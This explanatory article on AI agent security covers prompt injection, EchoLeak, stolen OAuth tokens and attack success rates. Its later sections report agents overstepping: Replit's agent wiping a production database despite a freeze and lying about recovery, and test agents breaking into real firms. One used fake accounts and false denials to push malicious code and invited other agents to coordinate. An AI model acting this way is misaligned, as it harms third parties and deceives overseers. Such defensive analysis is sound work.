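# Security risks of AI agents that use tools: data leaks, unauthorised API use and covert coordination between agents

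## How AI agents act through tools and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out through software and reading the result before choosing again. The actions available to it are its tools. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, so the user has to carry out any actions it suggests. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes users working through a model's suggested steps one by one in calendars, ticket systems and customer databases. An agent takes those steps itself, so it needs access to real accounts.

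That access makes agents convenient, but it also creates security risks. Agents can expose data to people who have no right to it, use accounts for things their tasks never called for, and coordinate with each other in ways that the people running them did not approve and cannot easily see. All of these risks arise through the same few mechanisms, which one ordinary office task can illustrate.

### One task, step by step

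Suppose a small company has an assistant agent that reads the support inbox, looks up each customer who writes in, and sends a reply. One customer asks when her order will arrive.

The program that runs the agent starts by sending the model one long text. It contains the company's standing instructions, the task, and a description of each tool: its name, what it does and what inputs it takes. The assistant has three tools, one for reading mail, one for searching the customer database and one for sending mail. From there:

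1. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the mail-reading tool and fills in its inputs.
2. The program turns the call into a request to the mail service and attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the caller may use the service.
3. The mail service checks the credential and returns the unread messages.
4. The program adds the messages to the text so far and sends all of it to the model again.
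5. The model outputs the next call, a database search for the customer's email address.

The database checks the request against its own credential and returns the customer's record. The model then drafts a reply and outputs a call to the sending tool. The mail service checks the credential again and sends the email.

The model does not directly access external systems such as an email inbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own"; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide likewise describes the application executing the code. Other software can therefore always intervene between the model's output and its effect, and most security controls for agents operate at this stage.

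*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, reduces the loop to four stages: plan, select a tool, execute and update state. The agent repeats these stages until it reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue. The agent's trace is the ordered record of its actions and their results. Here the trace has three entries (read, search, send), but an agent that works for hours on a software project can leave a far longer one.

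### Tokens and scopes

The mail service and the database each offer an API, an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. Programs used APIs long before language models existed, and the existing arrangements for deciding who may call an API now apply to agents too.

A crude way to let an outside program use your account is to give it your password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used internet standard, lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form, and it gets far more access than it needs. The owner also cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all of them.

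OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents what the holder may do (its scope) and for how long (its lifetime). In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She approves the request after logging in to an authorization server that the site trusts. The server issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to the photo site. The site validates the token before releasing the photos, and the printing service never learns her password. A program can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire, so its access can continue long after the user approved it.

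Services differ in how finely their scopes divide an account. Google offers separate Gmail scopes for viewing messages and for sending them, and a broader one that covers reading, composing and sending. It also offers a narrow scope that reveals a message's labels and headers but not its body. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. The support assistant needs to read and send email. If its token covered only reading, its first two steps would work, but the mail service would refuse the third.

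Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task needs. OAuth scopes apply this principle by limiting the kinds of action a program can take. Gmail's sending scope, for example, allows a program to send email, but the program holding the token decides which customer gets which answer.

### Connectors

Many developers now link agents to services through a connector standard instead of writing separate code for each service. The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. When the MCP project released a new version on July 28, 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

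MCP connects a host, which is the application that contains the agent, to one or more servers. Each server wraps one outside service and publishes a list of tools for it, and the host runs a separate client for each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture document, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the information it needs, with no access to the other servers. The support assistant's mail server therefore can't read the customer database. It can still receive part of a customer's record if the model includes that part in an email, which a helpful reply requires.

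The Model Context Protocol leaves the choice of tool to the model. Its tools page recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and the protocol does not prescribe how an application presents its tools to the user. Authorization is also optional. Where a remote server uses it, the client must send a token with every request, and the server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue specifically for it. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should refuse the request and name the scope that the operation needs. The client can then request a token with that scope. Servers that run on the user's own machine follow a looser rule and take their credentials from the local environment.

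### Handing work to another agent

Agents can also communicate with each other. Dehghantanha lists messaging between agents as a common tool, alongside web browsing and file access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) includes communication with peer agents in its definition of an agent.

Suppose the customer wants a refund, and the company has a second agent for billing. In a simple set-up, the support assistant outputs a tool call containing a message that identifies the customer and order and requests the refund. The billing agent's program adds that message to the billing agent's text as its task. The billing agent then runs its own loop, with different tools and credentials, and its result goes back to the support assistant like any other tool result.

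After the hand-over, the billing agent works from the support assistant's account of the case, which may leave out or distort what the customer wrote. The payment service receives the billing agent's credential, so its records may not show that the request began with an email from outside the company.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When the support assistant drafts its reply, the model's input contains the company's instructions, the customer's email and her database record, one after another. The company wrote the instructions, but a stranger wrote the email. A human employee would easily tell the two apart. The model may well do so most of the time, but its design doesn't guarantee it.

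In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the two attacks to explain why prompt injection is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the user's input separately from the command, as a parameter, which the database engine always treats as data. A language model has no such separation. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words, not access tokens) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark off untrusted text or train the model to give its instructions priority, and David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. But the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection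 as thoroughly as parameters fixed SQL injection.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The applicant never has access to the recruiter's system. An agent with an inbox is even easier to attack, since anyone who knows the address can send it text.

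The assistant can't simply ignore every request it finds in an email, because answering such requests is its job. "Please tell me when my order will arrive" and "please send me the other customers' addresses" are both instructions from an outsider, but a customer is entitled to make only the first. The problem is therefore about authority as much as language, and it arose in computer security long before language models existed.

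### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also gathered statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them to a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

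Users could ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One user named the billing file, which the user's own authority would not have been enough to open. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The billing information was lost.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without permission to use the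 billing file would have no capability for it to give. In MCP's advice to server developers, an identifier for something like a shopping basket is likewise "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller may use it.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The support assistant fits this description because it has the company's access to the mail service and the database, and it takes in text from people who have access to neither. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers could in principle repair Hardy's compiler, because separate code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, and each piece could invoke the proper authority. In an agent, one model produces every tool call from all the preceding text, so engineers have no line of code where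 they could specify on whose behalf it is acting.

### Three harms and their causes

Data exfiltration means moving data to a person or place not entitled to it. It typically happens because an AI agent follows an outsider's instruction. For example, someone emails a support inbox and tells the assistant to include another customer's address in its reply, and the assistant does so. Security researchers have already made production systems leak data in much the same way.

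In autonomous API misuse, an agent uses an interface or credential beyond what its task authorised, without a person directing that use. The cause is the agent's own pursuit of its task. For example, the database might reject the assistant's search because the assistant's token has permissions that are too narrow. The assistant then finds an administrator's key in a shared folder, uses it to get the record and sends a good answer. This case involves no attack and fits none of the categories in Dehghantanha's threat model: outside attackers, providers of malicious content, saboteurs in the supply chain, insiders and hijacked services.

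Covert collusion is coordination between agents that harms their operators or others, and that the operators did not authorise and cannot easily see. It arises from how the agents interact. For example, if the company scores both its agents on how fast they close cases, the billing agent might come to approve every refund the support assistant requests, while the assistant stops flagging doubtful ones. The company would then lose money even though each agent stayed within its permissions.

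The categories can overlap, because exfiltration is an outcome and the other two are ways for things to go wrong. An agent that posts confidential files on a public site to get its work done has leaked data with no outsider involved. Overlapping cases are better classified by cause. If a planted email leads the assistant to use the administrator's key, whoever planted it directed that use, so the case belongs with prompt injection. So does a case where two agents merely pass a planted instruction along.

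### Request-level controls

Most of the protections agents inherit from ordinary software are request-level controls, which allow or block each prompt, tool call or API request based on its own content and credential. The assistant's reply to the customer might pass through three of these controls before it is sent.

A content filter scans the draft and blocks it if it contains, for example, something that looks like a payment card number. An access check verifies that the token is genuine, still valid and meant for this service, and that its scope includes sending. A rate limit counts the requests made with one credential and refuses any above a ceiling, perhaps a hundred emails an hour. That count is the only information it keeps about earlier requests.

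MCP requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It also recommends that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. If the user sees only that one call, the confirmation is a request-level control carried out by a person. The July 2026 version makes request-level checks easier to apply. Each request is now self-contained and carries the tool's name in a header, which is separate from the request's contents, so a gateway between agent and server can authorize or count calls without reading those contents.

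The reply about the delivery date passes all three checks because it contains no card number, the token allows the agent to send email, and it is the fourth email of the hour.

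## How data leave through an agent's permitted tools

An email that gave one customer's home address to a stranger could pass the same three checks as the reply about the delivery date, and the company has permitted every step that leads to it.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

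- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The support assistant has all three parts, because its database holds private data, anyone can write to its inbox, and its sending tool can email any address. If the model complies with a stranger's request for another customer's details, the stranger gets them without having to break into any system.

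Removing any one of these three capabilities blocks this route. An agent without access to private data may obey a planted instruction, but it has nothing worth stealing. If the agent never reads anything an outsider could have written, an outsider can't plant the instruction. If it can't send anything out, whatever it collects stays inside the company.

For the support assistant, each removal has a drawback. Disconnecting the database would not be enough, because the inbox contains private data in other customers' letters as well as untrusted content. If the assistant read only mail from staff, it could not answer customers. Restricting the sending tool is the most practical option. The assistant could write drafts for an employee to check and send, which takes the employee's time but leaves the rest of the work automated.

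Some of the ways data can leave are easy to overlook, though. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can send information out with it, even if the request only loads an image. An agent without a tool meant for sending data may therefore still be able to leak it. Even if every such route were blocked, an injected instruction could still make the assistant delete messages or tell a customer something false.

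Connector standards make it easy to assemble the dangerous combination by accident. A user might link an agent to a web search server, a calendar and the company's files, all from different makers. Each maker may have built its own server carefully, but none of them reviewed the servers together. Sometimes a single server provides the whole combination. The official MCP server from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, could read public bug reports (which anyone may file), read private code, and submit proposed code changes that could leak the private code. Researchers showed in 2025 that these abilities together let an outsider extract private data.

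Untrusted content can also reach an agent through the descriptions of its tools. Chu describes malicious MCP servers that put instructions in these descriptions, so an agent connected to such a server reads an attacker's text before it opens any messages.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's emails and other work data to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security firm, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

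The attacker only had to send the target an email. The target did not have to open it or click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. When the target later asked Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email, such as leave of absence, Copilot found the email, followed its instructions, collected information from the target's earlier chats and sent it to the attacker's server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the reachable data more broadly, as anything in Copilot's context, the text the model uses to answer.

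Microsoft used a classifier to screen content for prompt injection, other software to remove links and images that might carry data out, and a browser rule to restrict which outside servers a page could contact. The researchers got past all of these safeguards. The rest of the activity looked like normal use. An email arrived, an employee asked a question, and Copilot searched a mailbox it was allowed to search.

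Microsoft finished repairing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on June 11, and customers had no public warning during the months between the report and the repair.

Aim Security has a commercial interest in making AI flaws sound serious, but Microsoft also considered this one serious, calling it critical and scoring it 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited risk that an attacker could alter data, which the US score leaves out.

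Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, treats EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim's claim to have found the first "zero-click" vulnerability in AI, one that needs no click from the victim, makes the attack sound newer than it was.

Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak on a real product, and there is no sign that criminals used it. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed its exploitation status as "none" on June 14, 2025. Neither statement rules out earlier use, because victims would have had little to notice.

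In *The lethal trifecta*, Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of the same general kind, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the stolen data took, which left the model just as easy to manipulate. A vendor can block such routes in a product it controls, but not for a user who has connected tools from several companies.

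### The attacks of July 2026

A year later, researchers were still finding ways to make agents act against their users. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams demonstrated four different ways to break AI agents within about ten days in July 2026.

Manifold Security found that any other browser extension (a small add-on program) could start one of the nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, as though the user had asked for it. The assistant would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. It did this silently if the user had switched on a setting that lets it act without asking. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users with that setting on.

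This flaw resembles the one in Hardy's compiler more than EchoLeak. The other extension had no access of its own to the mailbox but could use the assistant's, because the assistant's software did not check that the instruction came from the user. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have carried out the task, since the instruction came through a channel meant for the user. Better resistance to prompt injection therefore wouldn't have fixed the flaw, which had to be repaired in the software around the model.

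The July research also covered poisoned memory. Some agents save notes from one session and reload them in the next to remember a user's preferences or the state of a project. Chu explains that a document the agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt this memory and change what the agent does weeks later in an unrelated session. In one experiment that Chu surveys, attackers who could only send an agent ordinary queries planted false memories 98.2% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how often the agent then acted on them.

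If an agent has memory, the three conditions for a leak also need not hold at the same time. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday with no access to private data, and handles payroll on Friday with no access to the web. Each session looks safe on its own, but if the agent keeps its notes from Monday, the payroll session will contain untrusted content.

### Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift theft

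In August 2025, thieves took data from many companies through the connections of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. They did this without giving the agent any instructions. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and connected it to Salesforce, a service where many of them keep customer records. To make those connections work, Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts.

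The theft began when someone got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, according to company findings quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From August 8 to at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's security analysts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The tokens were genuine, so the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

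Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, detailed its own losses in *The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (2025). The thieves entered its Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days exploring it. On August 17 they exported the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare's investigators reconstructed the events from other logs. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. Cloudflare did not learn that the theft had affected it until August 23, six days after the export.

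The stolen text included customers' contact details and their messages to support staff. Some customers had pasted in passwords or keys while describing a problem, although Cloudflare does not ask for them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

Google's analysts concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, having seen them search the exported Salesforce data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. One stolen token can therefore expose credentials for other accounts. On August 28 Google added that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

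Unlike EchoLeak, this was a confirmed theft, with evidence from Google's investigation and a victim's own logs. The thieves bypassed the model, so training the agent to resist planted instructions would not have stopped them. The harm depended on how much each token could access, how long it stayed valid, and how quickly someone noticed the unauthorised use.

### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can also expose data when nobody is trying to steal it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the computer's stored settings, including working passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed passwords for live production systems and access tokens for personnel systems.

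An agent that opens a configuration file to check one setting passes the whole file to its model, including any passwords that a programmer might have skimmed past and forgotten. The model often runs on another company's servers, in which case the passwords have been sent outside the organisation before the agent decides what to do next. They may also remain in the agent's trace and the program's logs, or appear in something the agent writes later, such as a bug report. Someone could later steal them from any of these copies.

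Filters that look for planted instructions can't stop this kind of leak, because it doesn't involve any. Telling the agent to be careful may not have a lasting effect, since agents, in Udinmwen's account, lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. Keeping secrets out of the files and settings that the agent can read is more dependable.

The evidence here is weaker than for the Drift theft. The article is tagged with NordLayer, a security vendor, and its AI Scout product, so the account may come from a company that sells protection against such leaks. The "confession" in the headline is weak evidence on its own, because a model can write a convincing apology for something it did not do. Still, the mechanism is ordinary, and any agent with broad access to a developer's computer could leak secrets in the same way. With no outside thief involved, agents have also taken data by attacking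 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so such leaks are not always accidental.

### How often agents obey planted instructions

Resistance to injection matters most for attacks like EchoLeak, where the data leave only if the model follows the injected instructions. Researchers measure this resistance with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the agent to do something it shouldn't.

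The largest early test was a public competition, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 leading models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks, in which participants typed to the agent themselves, and 27.1% for indirect attacks, in which they planted instructions in material from a third party. For attempts to extract confidential information, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives only about 3.4%, so these averages must weight the attempts in some other way.

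On a selected subset of the challenge, ten queries brought the attack success rate close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

Attacks succeeded less often in a second large competition, which tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from the 2025 results suggests progress, but the two competitions used different models and scenarios, so the drop is not a clean measure of improvement.

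The same model can also get very different results in different tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. That is more than nine times its rate in the competition. The competition figure includes clumsy and half-finished attempts, while the benchmark uses attacks chosen for their strength. The benchmark is therefore more relevant to an operator worried about a skilled attacker.

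The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat compared results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempted attacks failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a browser.

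Later models from OpenAI show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI then described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the company's assessment of its own product. It indicates improvement, but an operator would also need to know how often attacks still succeed and under what conditions.

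### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.5%, the lowest rate in the 2026 competition, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. The chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt, or at the eighth if *p* is 8.5%, the highest rate in that competition. Sending 139 emails to an agent that reads a public inbox costs almost nothing.

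The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that earlier failures reveal nothing about later ones. Real attacks don't behave so neatly, as the benchmark results for Claude Opus 4.5 show:

| Attempts | Formula, with *p* = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred. A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If the model always resisted in half of the test scenarios and gave way 9.4% of the time in the other half, the average success rate for a single attempt would still be 4.7%. After 100 attempts, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in every vulnerable scenario, for a total of about 50%.

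Variation of this kind always makes the result lower than the formula predicts. This only partly reassures operators, because some set-ups are much more vulnerable than the average suggests, and an operator may not know whether theirs is one of them. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts, because their chance of success rises with each attempt.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. An attacker who sends one malicious email to each of 10,000 companies' agents, with a 0.5% chance of success per email, can expect about 50 successes on average, even if the attempts aren't independent. Each company would see at most one suspicious message. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools to attack agents in this way, so operators should not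 expect injection to remain mainly a research activity.

Many vendors sell filters meant to catch injected instructions before the model reads them. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of those that advertise a catch rate of 95%, which he considers a failing grade in web security. A filter that missed 5% of attacks would still help. If the model followed 0.5% of the attacks that got through, the success rate per attempt would be 0.025%, and an attacker would need about 2,800 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 139 without the filter. But this calculation assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. Many filters are themselves language models, and an attack that works on one model may well work on another.

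Some agent designs restrict where data can go, regardless of what the model outputs. For example, if the support assistant's program blocks messages that would send one customer's data to another, it does so no matter how many emails an attacker writes or whether the model follows the instructions in one of them.

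## When agents use APIs and credentials beyond their task

A rule like that one stops a harm that somebody foresaw, but an agent can also finish its task in unexpected ways, with no attacker involved and often using access that its operator gave it.

### Permission and authorisation

A model that can write a database search can also write a command that deletes every record, so the support assistant could delete the company's customer list. Whether it has permission to do so depends on its credential, which may allow deletion only because full access was quicker to set up. Authorisation, unlike permission, depends on what the person who set the task meant the agent to do, and someone who asks for a reply about a late delivery does not mean to authorise a deletion.

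A service can check whether an agent's token permits an action, but it usually can't check whether the user's task authorises it, because the token contains no information about the task. A token that allows deletion allows it even when the user only asked the agent to look up a phone number. The limits of the task come from the user's instructions, and partly from things the user left out because a human colleague would know them. These limits can be unclear, so an agent told to "clean up the test data" might reasonably delete a table the user wanted to keep.

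Autonomous API misuse can happen when an agent's credentials allow more than it was authorised to do, or when it uses a credential that nobody gave it, such as an administrator's key in a shared folder. If the agent uses that key to look up a customer, the database accepts the key because it is genuine, and the log records the lookup as the administrator's.

### Coding agents and live data

Coding agents provide the clearest everyday cases, because they can often run any command that the developer could. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent ran commands that emptied the live (production) database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he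 tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

Lemkin's instruction was very clear, but it existed only as text in the conversation. The command the database received was valid, and the agent had permission to send it. Replit's fix narrowed the agent's permissions, which helps even when an agent ignores its user. The false statement about the restore could also have caused harm, because a more trusting user might have given up on recoverable data.

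AI companies have seen similar behaviour in their own agents. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. In pilot use inside the company, the model also aggressively acquired authentication tokens. A May 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents gained access rights they were not supposed to have, and some tried to cover their tracks.

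Being denied access to a service can lead an agent to go beyond its task. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, described experiments in which agents received "access denied" errors and then decided, without being prompted, that a cyberattack was the right way to finish the job.

Newer Claude models have failed less often on at least one test of destructive actions in production systems. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. But a good score for one model may reveal little about the next. Anthropic's pre-release checks of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, gave no warning of how it would behave in two sets of tests in 2026.

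### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

AI developers measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information (the flag). On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar incidents.

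*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, affecting three organisations in total. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environments. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

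Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. The model collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real at some point in its written reasoning and carried on. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account and retrieved users' chat histories.

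Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI's security systems removed it, within an hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

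In the sixth run, which used an unreleased research model, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

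Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic considered this encouraging but warned against concluding much from three cases. The result looked less encouraging when researchers later replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised the real company, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

By September Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, in transcripts its first search had missed. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The company also withdrew its July judgement that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because that judgement had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

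### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem two days before Anthropic's disclosure. It had been comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

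AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated computing environment they ran in.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It found an open-source project on GitHub that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent then opened a second account, used it to pose as an independent reviewer and endorse the change, and emailed the project's maintainers under invented identities. A member of the public grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malware. The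 agent denied this and used the second account to support its denial. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it then replaced the malicious code with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accidental mistake.

A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the member of the public was testing its code.

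Anyone can open a GitHub account and propose a change to a public project, so the agent needed only an ordinary user's permissions, not a stolen credential. GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service, but when a request arrives, software mostly cannot check whether it breaks those terms or exceeds the limits of a task.

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, although AISI was assessing each agent independently.

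AISI discovered this because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing filters. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the attacks and that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It had not expected the agents to target real people.

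### Faulty tests and impossible tasks

Anthropic's models reached the internet because of the misconfiguration, and the company believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. AISI's connection was open by design, so a misconfiguration can't explain its case. An open connection alone doesn't explain why agents act without authorisation either, since AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs.

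Some agents looked beyond their targets because they could not complete their task. Anthropic's research model did so only after its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit the exercise, but the quit command was broken, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. When researchers replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

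At AISI, errors in the prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the exercise. In other runs, agents overstepped even though they had the information they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

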